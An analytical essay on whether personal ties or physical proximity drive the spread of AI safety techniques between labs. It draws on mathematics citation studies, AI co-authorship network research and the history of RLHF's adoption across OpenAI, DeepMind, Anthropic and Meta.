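The model multiplies awareness by relevance because a researcher will cite a paper only if they know about it and it is relevant to their work. Even a friend's paper goes uncited if its subject is unrelated. Personal ties raise awareness, while distance, national borders and language differences lower it. Relevance depends on the cited paper and on the field and year of the paper that might cite it.

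To estimate these effects, Head and colleagues used a logit, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes. It works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In simplified form,

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = e^{\alpha} \times e^{\gamma G} \times e^{\lambda L}$$

*P* is the probability of a citation, *α* is relevance, *G* is a geographic barrier and *L* is a tie. The coefficients *γ* and *λ* measure how strong the barrier and the tie are. If there is no tie, *L* is 0 and the last term equals 1, so the odds don't change. A tie multiplies the odds by *e<sup>λ</sup>*. For academic siblings, *λ* was 0.663, which nearly doubles the odds.

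Head and colleagues gave *α* a separate value for every combination of cited paper, citing field and citing year. In effect, they compared papers from the same field and year that could all have cited the same earlier work. If papers by former students of that work's author cited it more often than the others did, the difference counted as an effect of ties. Without this adjustment, the estimated effects of ties were far larger.

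The main sample contained 29,404 citations from papers published between 1980 and 2009, plus controls that had not cited the same work. The table shows the coefficients as the percentage by which each barrier lowered the odds of citation. The figure for different universities excludes the further reduction due to the distance between them.

| Barrier | Ignoring ties | Counting all 14 ties |
|---|---|---|
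| Different universities | 71.1% | 43.5% |
| Each doubling of distance | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Different countries | 20.7% | 8.6% |
| Different official languages | 7.9% | 2.5% |

Personal ties accounted for roughly half of the effect of geography, and the remaining effect of language was not statistically significant. The largest barrier left was being at different universities. By these estimates, after accounting for ties, increasing the distance between two universities from 10 to 5,000 kilometres lowers the odds by about 21%, less than half the reduction from being at different universities. If AI safety is similar, sharing a building may matter more for researchers from two labs than having offices a few streets apart in King's Cross.

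However, some of the university effect could come from specialisation. Head and colleagues mention that Rutgers and the City University of New York are only 45 kilometres apart and both publish a lot of set theory, yet they don't cite each other's papers in that field. This seems to be because the New York mathematicians specialise in two subfields while those at Rutgers cover the whole area. Conversely, if a department hired several people with the same narrow interest, they would cite each other partly because their topics are so close.

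Past co-authorship was the strongest tie, multiplying the odds of a citation by 4.8, similar to Singh's fourfold effect for inventors. Authors cited their own adviser's work at about four times the normal odds by the mathematics paper's main estimate, although its introduction gives the odds as seven times higher. Advisers cited their former students at about three times the normal odds. Authors also cited their adviser's adviser at nearly three times the normal odds, but there was no clear effect in the other direction.

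Head and colleagues see this imbalance as a sign that citations follow teaching. This is plausible, but deference could also produce it, since a young mathematician has more reason to flatter an eminent elder than the reverse. Their better evidence is that ties mattered most for the papers people are least likely to find without help. An average tie raised the odds of citation by 86% for well-cited papers and 113% for those with three citations or fewer. It raised them by 72% for older papers and 105% for those up to nine years old, and by 77% within a field and 121% between fields. Loyalty to friends would not obviously produce the same pattern.

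Diemer and Regan found that informal ties had a larger effect on citations to older or "forgotten" patents. This doesn't necessarily contradict the result for new theorems, because forgotten patents and new theorems are both easy to miss.

Another possible explanation is that people trust those they have ties to. Mathematicians may know about a paper but be unsure whether its proof is correct, and may rely on a proof from their adviser because the adviser's earlier proofs have been correct. Head and colleagues acknowledge that their results also fit this explanation. Trust may matter even more in AI safety, where a lab has usually heard of a published technique but may not know whether it works outside the original experiments. A trusted friend who has tried the technique can quickly tell the lab's researchers whether it worked.

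### What a 46% rise in the odds means

An average tie raised the odds of a citation by 80% in the main estimates and by 46% with the strictest controls for subject. These are relative increases in the odds, not percentage-point increases in the probability.

If a researcher has a 10% chance of citing a paper, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111. A tie that raises the odds by 46% brings them to 0.162. Probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the chance of a citation rises from 10% to about 14% (0.162 / 1.162).

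The same increase in odds adds less to the probability of a citation when citations are very rare. Across the full set of mathematics papers, about 9 in 100,000 possible citations occurred. Raising the odds by 46% would bring that to about 13 in 100,000, and multiplying them by seven would bring it to 63, so researchers would still not cite most papers by people they know.

Adoption of a safety technique may be much more common. A frontier lab has a limited number of methods to choose from, and might have an even chance of adopting a prominent one. Raising even odds by 46% takes the probability from 50% to 59%. Nobody has shown that the mathematicians' figure applies to AI labs, but a study of adoption should report probabilities. Depending on how likely adoption was to begin with, a 46% increase in the odds could be too small to notice or large enough to change what a lab does.

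### Why the three answers differ

The studies recorded different ties. Singh's ties came only from shared patents, which are a small part of working life. When Head and colleagues included just three career ties in the mathematics study (co-authorship, having been colleagues, and having worked at the same place at different times), the coefficient on distance shrank by 29% and the coefficient on being at different universities by only 7%. In the slightly different sample with all 14 ties, the coefficients shrank by 46% and 54%. If they had recorded fewer ties, they might have reported a result much closer to Singh's 17%.

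This problem affects any study of AI safety that relies on co-authorship, because the effect of unrecorded ties will look like an effect of place. The study could easily find that proximity matters more than ties simply because papers give more complete information about researchers' locations than about their personal ties.

The Italian study's result is more extreme partly because it removed people who had cited their own earlier work. The result also depends on the size of the area. Localization disappeared within cities but fell by only half within regions, about the same reduction as for mathematicians.

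Personal ties are likely to explain more of the effect of distance on citations in papers than in patents, even if knowledge moves the same way in both. Mathematicians choose which theorems to cite, whereas many patent citations come from examiners who have never met the inventor. Ties between inventors can't explain an examiner's choice of patent, except where the inventions are similar. AI safety research is closer to mathematics in this respect, although its techniques also need engineering.

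Studies also disagree because they cover different periods. In mathematics, the effect of distance on citations fell by two thirds between 1990 and the late 2000s. For citing papers published from 2005 to 2009, Head and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of distance after accounting for ties, though distance still mattered when they left ties out. Between American mathematicians, distance had no significant effect at any time in the study. The effect of ties did not weaken. An extra tie raised the odds of a citation by 72% around 1990 and by 94% around 2007.

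Head and colleagues suggest that cheaper phone calls and flights let people keep in touch with distant colleagues, which would make distance less important and ties more important. The real price of an international call from the United States fell by 95% between 1990 and 2007. Head and colleagues could not test this explanation because too many things changed at once. They point out that the spread of the internet is not a very good explanation, because ties should have become less useful if search engines and online papers had made everything equally easy to find.

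Kwon and colleagues found the opposite trend in American patents, with localization increasing between the 1976 and 2006 patents. They did not measure ties, so the increase may reflect inventors' networks becoming more local. Localization may also have followed different trends in mathematics and industrial invention. None of the studies that measured individual ties covers the period in which frontier labs have existed, and the mathematics data end in 2009, before video calls were routine at work.

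### Why "ties rather than place" goes too far

If the effect of distance shrinks when a study accounts for personal ties, distance may still have mattered if people formed those ties because they were near each other.

In a hypothetical example, researchers who have a tie adopt each other's techniques 10% of the time, and strangers do so 2% of the time, wherever they live. Ties exist between 20% of pairs in the same city but only 5% of pairs in different cities. The overall adoption rate is then 3.6% for pairs in the same city and 2.4% for pairs in different cities, so researchers in the same city are 50% more likely to adopt each other's techniques. This difference disappears when tied pairs are compared only with tied pairs, and strangers only with strangers.

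Whether a lab would benefit from moving to the city depends on how people there formed their ties. If they formed them by running into one another repeatedly, a lab that moved there would gradually acquire the same contacts, and its adoption rate would rise from 2.4% towards 3.6%. But if the ties date from graduate school, and old classmates merely happened to settle in the same city, moving there would not raise its adoption rate. The citation records and the statistical result look the same in both cases.

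There is good evidence that distance affects who works together. *Effects of Social Ties in Knowledge Diffusion* (2016) cites research on Brazil by Sidone and colleagues, which found that every additional 100 kilometres between two researchers made them 16% less likely to collaborate, on average. At that rate, researchers 500 kilometres apart would be less than half as likely to collaborate as those in the same place.

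Modern communications have not stopped distance from limiting co-authorship between countries. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, examined 39 million papers from 95 countries. After adjusting for how much each city published and for national preferences, they found that their measure of how strongly distance limits international co-authorship rose from 0.37 in 2000 to 0.48 in 2022. The equivalent figure for international citations never exceeded about 0.02, so distance had little effect on whose work researchers cited.

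If co-authorship helps techniques to spread, place matters indirectly even in a field where everyone reads the same papers online. But Wu and colleagues did not check whether co-authors were responsible for the citations, so the study supports only the link from distance to ties. Wu and colleagues also found that scientists who moved abroad began to collaborate mainly with people in their new country, while the sources of their citations changed much less. This fits less well with the idea that co-authorship spreads techniques. However, most of those citations came from third countries both before and after the move, so a change among a few new colleagues could easily be lost in the total.

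Ties can also outlast the place that produced them, as some did among the mathematicians. About 30% of the mathematicians worked at the university that had awarded their doctorate, having either stayed or returned, and only 18% had moved more than 5,000 kilometres away. As a result, 51% of pairs with a tie lived in the same country, compared with 16% of pairs without one. Many of these people were close together because of a tie they had formed years earlier. Even so, most of the original ties came from having been in the same department, so place had mattered at the start of their careers, and an address from twenty years later is a poor measure of that early effect.

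Mathematicians who had once been colleagues but had since moved to different universities still had about 46% higher odds of citing each other than strangers did, with all the other ties taken into account. Some of this is probably due to common interests, but part of it may be a lasting effect of having worked in the same building. Head and colleagues recommend visits to foreign universities and doctoral study abroad as ways to build wider networks.

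Much shorter meetings may help as well. Head and colleagues examined attendance at the Joint Mathematics Meetings, an annual American conference with about 1,459 presenters and organisers each year. Merely attending the same conference had a negligible effect on citations, but the odds of a citation were 8.3 times higher if the potential citing author was there when the other paper was presented. People choose conferences partly for the talks, so the presentation can't explain the whole increase. But mathematicians were less likely to attend when the conference was further away, and the venue changed every year. A researcher could therefore miss a useful result because of where that year's meeting was held, even if neither author had moved.

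## Who writes with whom in AI safety?

Author lists on papers are the nearest substitute AI safety has for the Mathematics Genealogy Project, since no database records every researcher's supervisor, classmates and former colleagues. Several teams have built co-author networks from these lists, first for AI in general and more recently for AI safety.

### Distance and co-authorship in AI

AI researchers are less likely to write together the farther apart they are, even though they can share nearly all their code and data online. *Proximity Matters* (Toobaee, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2024) covers 45,738 AI publications by 153,720 authors. It uses three years of records on each pair of authors to predict whether the two would write together in a separate two-year period. All else being equal, a 10% increase in distance lowered the chance that they would by 3 to 7%. If those reductions compound,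 doubling the distance would lower it by roughly 20 to 40%. Among mathematicians, doubling the distance lowered the odds of a citation by less than 5%. Distance seems to hinder working with people much more than reading their work, as Wu and colleagues also found for science as a whole.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though. The mathematics study separated the effect of distance from the larger effect of being at different universities. Toobaee and colleagues adjusted for country, research topic and shared co-authors, but not for whether two people had the same employer. Colleagues in the same lab are zero kilometres apart and often write together. In the Canadian part of the data, three-quarters of the pairs who wrote together worked less than seven kilometres apart, and many of them may have worked in the same building. We can therefore infer little from the estimate about rival labs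 in the same city.

The study also measured how closely two people were connected through other co-authors:

$$\text{closeness}_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{g_{ik}\, g_{jk}}{n_k}$$

Here *g<sub>ik</sub>* is the number of papers that *i* has written with a third person *k*, *g<sub>jk</sub>* is the number that *j* has written with *k*, and *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number that *k* has written in total. If Ana has written two papers with Ken, Ben has written three with him, and Ken has written six in total, then Ken adds 2 × 3 / 6 = 1 to the closeness of Ana and Ben. If Ken has written 60, he adds only 0.1, because someone that prolific has many co-authors who never meet.

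Researchers with closer ties were more likely to write together, and those ties mattered more the further apart they lived, perhaps because people on different continents need an introduction more than neighbours do. Singh found something similar among inventors, for whom living in the same region added little if they already had close ties. Ties and proximity seem to be partial substitutes, so living nearby might matter less in a small field where most people have a co-author in common than it does in AI generally.

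Physical distance also doesn't reflect political barriers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications and found that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, then entered a phase of "strategic bifurcation" from 2022. A joint paper between researchers in Beijing and San Francisco is probably harder to arrange now than in 2017, although the distance is the same.

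### Academics and company researchers

Frontier labs are companies, so the divide between companies and universities matters as much for safety techniques as any geographic border. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) covers about 127,000 AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2021 to 2025. In most months, 15% to 25% of them had both academic and company authors.

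To judge whether that is a lot, one has to allow for the size of teams, because a large team is more likely to include both kinds of author by chance. If a share *p<sub>A</sub>* of all authors are academics and a share *p<sub>I</sub>* work in industry, and teams form at random, the chance that a paper with *k* authors is mixed is

$$P(k) = 1 - p_A^k - p_I^k$$

The two subtracted terms are the chance that all the authors are academics and the chance that they all work for companies. If 70% of authors are academics, 83% of random five-author teams are expected to be mixed. If 20% of five-author papers are actually mixed, the ratio of actual to expected is 0.20 / 0.83, or 0.24.

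The real ratio was usually between 0.23 and 0.37. These figures are probably a little too low, because the software could not classify the affiliations on many papers, including over a third of those from 2025. When Maganur and Kejriwal inspected 50 of the unclassified papers from each year by hand and reassigned the rest in the same proportions, the ratio rose to between about 0.33 and 0.47.

Random mixing would mean that authors chose their co-authors at random from every AI researcher in the world. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge would also fall far short of that standard, because people mostly write with colleagues who work near them. A ratio of 0.3 is therefore weak evidence that academics and companies avoid each other. The trend is more informative. After the reassignment, mixed papers made up 27% of the total in 2021 and 28% in 2025, so the boom in AI research did not bring the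 two groups much closer together.

Citations cross the border more easily. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) sorted about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences by the funders named in their acknowledgements. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers more than the average for other kinds of paper, but by a margin of only 2%. Papers with public or charitable funding, and papers with no funder, were more strongly inclined to cite their own kind, although the study's full title refers to "greater insularity". The data end in 2022, before the labs became as secretive as they are now. The study also classifies papers by funder rather than employer, so a Stanford paper with a Google grant counts as industry-funded, while a paper by Google staff who thank nobody may count as unfunded.

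Academic and company papers have also become more alike. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) compared papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022 and found that the two groups increasingly mentioned the same methods, datasets and other specifics, and that knowledge flowed between them more evenly. Some of this convergence must come from common sources. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and academics and companies both adopted it because it worked. They didn't need a co-author at Google to read the paper. If safety techniques spread in the same way, counting joint papers will miss most of that spread.

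### A network of 200 safety papers

*What holds AI safety together?*, a project by social science PhD students at Columbia University, provides the most direct evidence about institutions in AI safety. The students collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, and drew two networks.

The first connects people. If a paper has *n* authors, each pair of them gets a tie of weight

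$$w = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

The pair on a two-author paper has a tie of weight 1, while each pair on a 50-author paper has a tie of weight 1/7. Without a discount like this, very large papers would dominate the network, since 50 authors form 1,225 pairs. The discount is only partial, so each person on the 50-author paper still has ties totaling 7 (49 ties of weight 1/7), compared with 1 for each person on the two-author paper.

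The second network connects institutions. If a paper has *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another, the tie between the two has weight

$$w = \ln(1 + ab)$$

A paper with five authors from each of two institutions has a weight of about 3.3, while a paper with nine authors from one institution and a single author from the other has a weight of about 2.3. The idea is that a collaboration is stronger if more people on both sides know each other. Papers from a single institution add nothing to any tie.

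The students then measured who was central. For people they used *betweenness centrality*, which counts how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others:

$$B(v) = \sum_{s,t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here, *σ<sub>st</sub>* is the number of shortest paths between persons *s* and *t*, and *σ<sub>st</sub>(v)* is the number of those that pass through *v*. Suppose two teams of four people have never worked with each other, but a ninth person, Priya, has written a paper with each team. There are 16 ways to pick one person from each team, and every path between those two people runs through Priya, so her betweenness is 16. Everyone else's is zero. A technique that could spread only through co-authors could not get from one team to the other without her.

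For institutions they used *eigenvector centrality*, in which a score depends on the scores of one's partners:

$$x_i = \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j$$

The score *x<sub>i</sub>* is the sum of the partners' scores, weighted by the strength of each tie and divided by a constant *λ*. A tie with Stanford, which has strong ties to other well-connected universities, raises the score more than an equally strong tie with a college that works with nobody else.

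Elite universities ranked highest for co-authorship ties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers in the collection but ranked much lower. The students conclude that the labs are insular, which is reasonable if it means that they mostly write without outside co-authors. A lab that publishes 20 papers written only by its own staff gains no ties, so its score is the same as if it had published nothing. But a low score doesn't mean that the lab's techniques stay inside the lab, since other labs can read all 20 papers.

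When labs write with outsiders, they seem to have little preference for other companies. The students calculated that the network's *assortativity* was 0.087, where 1 means institutions work only with their own type and about 0 means type makes no difference. This is compatible with the low ratio of mixed papers in AI as a whole, because assortativity measures only ties between institutions, while the ratio also falls with every paper that a company's staff write by themselves. Both results would follow if labs usually write alone and otherwise work with whoever is available. Two rival labs would then be more likely to share a partner, such as Berkeley or a non-profit, than to publish a paper together.

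Much of the network depends on people who have appeared under more than one affiliation. They made up under 10% of authors but over 60% of those in the top quarter for betweenness. Most had moved in mid-career, not from graduate school to a first job outside a university. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, an abstract for a sociology conference in August 2026, also describes researchers with "hybrid credentials" who link universities to companies. The abstract seems to come from the same project, so it adds little independent support.

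Part of that result would appear even if changing jobs created no useful ties, because high betweenness and multiple affiliations both require at least two papers and so tend to occur together. Someone with only one paper in the collection can't have changed affiliation between papers, and normally can't lie on the shortest path between two other people, because all of their co-authors are already tied to one another. A fairer test would take only authors with, say, three papers each and check whether those who had moved still lay on more of these paths than those who hadn't. They might well, but the difference would probably be smaller.

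More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network, so a chain of co-authors connects almost any two of them. But some of those chains may be longer than four steps, and Breschi and Lissoni found no effect on patent citations beyond that distance.

### Safety and ethics

Researchers are divided by subject as well as by employer. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the source of the map of 4,564 authors, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It narrowed them to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, first with a list of keywords and then with a language model. Safety here covers topics such as keeping a capable system under control, and ethics covers those such as bias and accountability.

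The study counted 1,233 authors who had worked only on safety and 1,003 who had worked only on ethics. It found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined two people in the same camp, compared with the roughly half expected if authors had chosen co-authors without regard to camp. This tendency of similar people to form ties is called *homophily*.

The separation may be weaker than 83.1% suggests, however, because another 2,328 authors, just over half of the total, had some of both safety and ethics in their work. The study also reports the within-camp share for safety researchers (73.5%) and for ethics researchers (68.2%). The three percentages are consistent only if every tie counted was within or between these two camps, so the calculation must have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a camp. If it left them out, the 83.1% covers only authors whose work fell entirely in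 one camp. On the other hand, the threshold for being classed as mixed is low, since a single ethics keyword in a safety paper is enough.

The abstract adds that "just 5% of papers" make more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but the results are about authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most ties, around 230 people, lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that "safety" and "ethics" became two random groups, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the paths. The best-connected people lie on most of the paths between any two groups in this network, so the 88.1% figure doesn't show that the two camps are unusually dependent on a few go-betweens.

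Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. This gap is a better sign of separation, and it is statistically clear but not enormous.

None of this concerns labs directly, but it shows how closely co-authorship follows subject matter. A fair test of whether co-authorship spreads techniques would therefore have to compare an inventor's co-authors with other people who study the same subject, similar to the comparison Thompson and Fox-Kean insisted on for patents.

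### Mentors and the organisations that get the credit

The labs look much less insular in conference papers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model classed 2,328 of these papers as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. The share of accepted papers classed as AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

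One can rank organisations by how many of these papers they led or by how many they had any part in:

| Rank | Led the paper | Any author affiliated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MATS (48) | Google DeepMind (107) |
| 2 | Mila (46) | OpenAI (74) |
| 3 | Google DeepMind (42) | Anthropic (51) |

Mila is an AI institute in Montreal. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a training programme that matches early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 safety papers but led only 42 of them, or about 40%.

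That is hard to reconcile with the picture of an insular lab unless the two collections contain different kinds of work, which they probably do. Labs publish a lot of in-house research on their own websites and never submit it to a conference. The Columbia students could include such work in a hand-picked list, but a count of conference papers leaves it out. The papers that reach conferences are more likely to have a student co-author who needs a publication.

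The first column also puts MATS and Mila higher, compared with the labs, than a uniform rule for choosing a leader would. A company counted as the leader only if its own authors led the work, whereas a training programme such as MATS counted as the host even if it appeared only in the acknowledgements. Mila sometimes got the credit for papers its members had only co-written or supervised.

A mentoring programme can distort all of these measures. Suppose a doctoral student from the University of Toronto spends a few months in MATS with a mentor from Anthropic. Their paper lists the student under the University of Toronto and the mentor under Anthropic, and it thanks MATS at the end. MATS is credited in the first column and Anthropic in the second. The network of institutions shows a tie between Anthropic and the University of Toronto, although the university had nothing to do with the project.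 If the mentor asks to be thanked instead of listed as an author, Anthropic does not appear in the record at all.

This could explain some of the universities' high rank in the 200-paper network. A commenter on *What holds AI safety together?* pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, almost as many as the whole collection. The commenter added that such programmes draw their mentors from other institutions. The students accepted that universities might appear central only as an artefact and promised to look for hidden mentors.

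Mentoring programmes are also a large source of new ties. A mentor who takes three students a year has had twelve after four years, and each may later work somewhere else. If two mentors from rival labs supervise the same student, their labs are two steps apart, even though neither company decided to collaborate. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that applications to the mentoring programme MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that getting in is almost as hard as getting into Harvard. Such strict selection makes the programme's influence hard to judge, because many of those admitted would have joined the labs without it.

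The programmes, like shared offices, also make co-author ties hard to separate from proximity. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, says on its website that "some papers only exist because their authors met at Constellation." Its featured publications include *Subliminal Learning*, on how one model can pass traits to another through apparently unrelated data, and *Persona Vectors*, on monitoring a model's character. Constellation does not specify which papers it means, and it has an obvious interest in making the claim. But if the claim is true of even a few papers, some of the field's co-author ties exist because of proximity.

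Most of the growth in safety research has come from people outside this circle. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to an established safety organisation, programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. The count misses perhaps one link in ten, far too few to reverse the trend. Hundreds of researchers have evidently learned enough about safety techniques to publish on them without any visible tie to the organisations that developed many of those techniques.

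### Few joint papers, many citations

Labs that rarely write with outsiders still have a great deal of influence on them, which we would not expect if co-authors were the main channel for safety techniques. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. It reports in a footnote "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the two groups, although experts constantly move between them.

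Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the universities. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper and its citations by author, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half. The gap therefore doesn't come from companies getting full credit for papers to which they contributed only one author. Across all generative AI research, the companies' papers averaged 78 citations each and the universities' averaged 22. The companies had fewer than a third of the papers but 60% of the citations.

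The true gap is probably wider, because the data lacked the citations to one of OpenAI's best-known papers, on training a model to follow instructions using people's ratings of its answers. That paper had about 13,000 citations, nearly three-quarters as many as all the OpenAI papers in the data combined.

Most of the people who cite a lab have never written with anyone there. People can hear about a technique without a tie to its creators, at least if it comes from a famous company. Head and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, where ties mattered least for papers that were already well cited. Co-authors may be more useful for spreading techniques from a little-known team at a small university, which an engineer at a frontier lab could easily miss.

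Citing a paper is still not the same as adopting its technique, and some researchers may cite a company's paper only because they used its model. The totals also combine citations from rival labs, which matter most here, with citations from everywhere else. Nobody has yet combined citations and ties in a study of safety papers. The Columbia students considered it but could not decide how to interpret citations or how to weight them in such a fast-moving field.

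### Gaps in the record

The studies disagree partly because they define the field differently. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an update of its earlier survey, uses one of the broadest definitions. The table shows how much the collections differ.

| Collection | Papers | Years | Method of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What holds AI safety together?* | 200 | 2015–2025 | By hand, from landmark papers and reading lists |
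| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178 | 2020–2025 | Language model, five companies and six universities |
| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2,328 | 2019–2026 | Language model, from titles and abstracts |
| *Mind the Gap!* | 6,442 | 2020–2025 | Keywords and a language model, including ethics |
| ETO | about 45,000 | 2018–2023 | Trained classifier with a broad definition |

A hand-picked collection of papers is the most likely to contain the techniques that people in the field care about, but also to make the field look close-knit. The students began with landmark papers and then searched for work by prominent researchers, which is bound to find prominent researchers who are connected to one another. About 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the students' 200 papers, and most of the people who wrote those 5,000 are not in the network.

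Conference papers have the opposite weakness. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, is prominent in the field, but only nine of the 2,328 papers were about it. Much of that work appears in blog posts and preprints. According to Transformer, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, and one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." If that attitude is widespread, conference data are especially likely to miss some of the closest ties in the field.

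Companies also hold papers back. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked drafts for anything unflattering, and that the prospect of this review discouraged people from starting some projects. Two researchers from different labs could develop a method together and never publish it, so their collaboration would not appear in any author list. Author lists also omit most of the social ties described in the same article, which reports that Bay Area researchers have friends, partners and colleagues working in the same few offices.

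A more serious problem for this question is that none of the safety networks records where people live. The Columbia students' network represents each institution as a single point, so Anthropic researchers in London and San Francisco appear in the same place. The most detailed geographic data in any of the safety studies are ETO's totals by country, which group Berkeley with Boston. The existing networks therefore can't show whether co-authors from different labs tend to live in the same city, let alone whether living there helps.

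Toobaee and colleagues also measured people's connections in earlier years than their joint papers, partly to avoid mistaking an effect for its cause. The safety networks don't show the order of events, because each combines five or ten years of papers. A lab might use a technique for a year, find a flaw in it and then invite the inventor to help write a paper about the flaw. The network would look the same if the inventor had taught the lab the technique.

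## How did four well-known safety techniques reach other labs?

A co-author network shows who could have told whom about a technique, but not how any particular technique spread. For a few well-known techniques, research papers and model reports show who invented them, who used them next and how long that took. Of the four techniques below, three are used to train a model to behave as people want, and the fourth is used to examine its internal workings.

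### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A formula that rewards good behaviour is hard to write, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's choices instead. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and its scores become the reward.

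The technique in its modern form dates from June 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it on Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model assumed that the chance of someone preferring clip 1 was

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

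where *R<sub>1</sub>* and *R<sub>2</sub>* are the total rewards it predicted for the two clips. If *R<sub>1</sub>* is higher by 1, people should pick clip 1 about 73% of the time. The robot kept practising while people judged new clips and the reward model updated its predictions. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these judgments, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

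Researchers at OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepMind in London wrote the paper together, so both labs had the technique from the start. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* argued that safety research should be open and collaborative so that people would adopt the best practices as widely as possible. DeepMind evidently expected joint work to help techniques spread.

But the basic idea was older than the collaboration. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that their feedback collection closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues. Neither Akrour nor Wilson was a co-author of the 2017 paper. The labs could have taken the core of RLHF from the published literature and then made it work at a larger scale.

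The paper also shows how affiliation data can mislead. The preprint gives only a Gmail address for one author, Tom Brown. DeepMind's announcement (2017) places him at OpenAI, while the conference version of the paper by Christiano and colleagues places him at Google Brain. A database could record two labs or three for the paper, depending on which version it used.

OpenAI applied the technique to language models in September 2019. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used it to make a model continue stories in a particular style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the vividly descriptive continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. The technique worked less well for summaries. Even with 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. OpenAI released the code, a smaller model and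 some of the human judgments.

This version also subtracted a penalty if the model drifted too far from where it started:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and *r* is the reward model's score. *π* and *ρ* are the probabilities that the new and original models give to that answer, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, a model can learn to write nonsense that scores well.

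Two other labs published papers on language models trained this way in the spring of 2022. In March, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described a DeepMind model trained to back up its answers with evidence. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on the 2019 paper at OpenAI, was a co-author. In April, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's assistant. Brown and Dario Amodei, who had worked on both the 2017 and 2019 papers, were co-authors.

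Both labs therefore had people who already knew the technique firsthand, yet they took about two and a half years to publish, the London lab a month before the San Francisco one. Anthropic did not exist for the first part of that period, but even OpenAI, which had used RLHF for summaries in 2020, did not publish InstructGPT, its general instruction-following model, until March 2022. OpenAI did not need to learn the technique from another lab, so slow communication is unlikely to be the main reason for the delay.

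Model size is a better explanation. Anthropic's researchers found that RLHF made small models considerably worse at standard tests, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well or better with it. The 2019 model had only 774 million parameters. RLHF became much more attractive once labs had models large enough to benefit from it.

Ideas also went from Anthropic to DeepMind. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) credits Amanda Askell of Anthropic with the idea of breaking alignment down into helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Nine months later, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) borrowed the idea for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, changing "honest" to "correct". Irving was the last author on the Sparrow paper.

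Labs without veterans of the OpenAI work seem to have been slower to adopt RLHF. Glaese and colleagues point out that Google's LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot 3, both from 2022, did not use reinforcement learning, although they did use people's ratings. Google's parent company also owned DeepMind, one of the two labs behind the 2017 paper. Neither common ownership nor the paper's fame led LaMDA's developers to use RLHF, though they may have known about it and thought simpler methods were good enough.

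Meta adopted RLHF in *Llama 2* (2023) with help from its competitors' data. Anthropic had published about 166,000 human comparisons and OpenAI about 190,000, which an engineer at Meta could download without knowing anyone at either company. Meta used public datasets such as these to start training its reward models while it collected 1.4 million comparisons of its own. It kept Anthropic's harmlessness data in the training mix for its final safety reward model.

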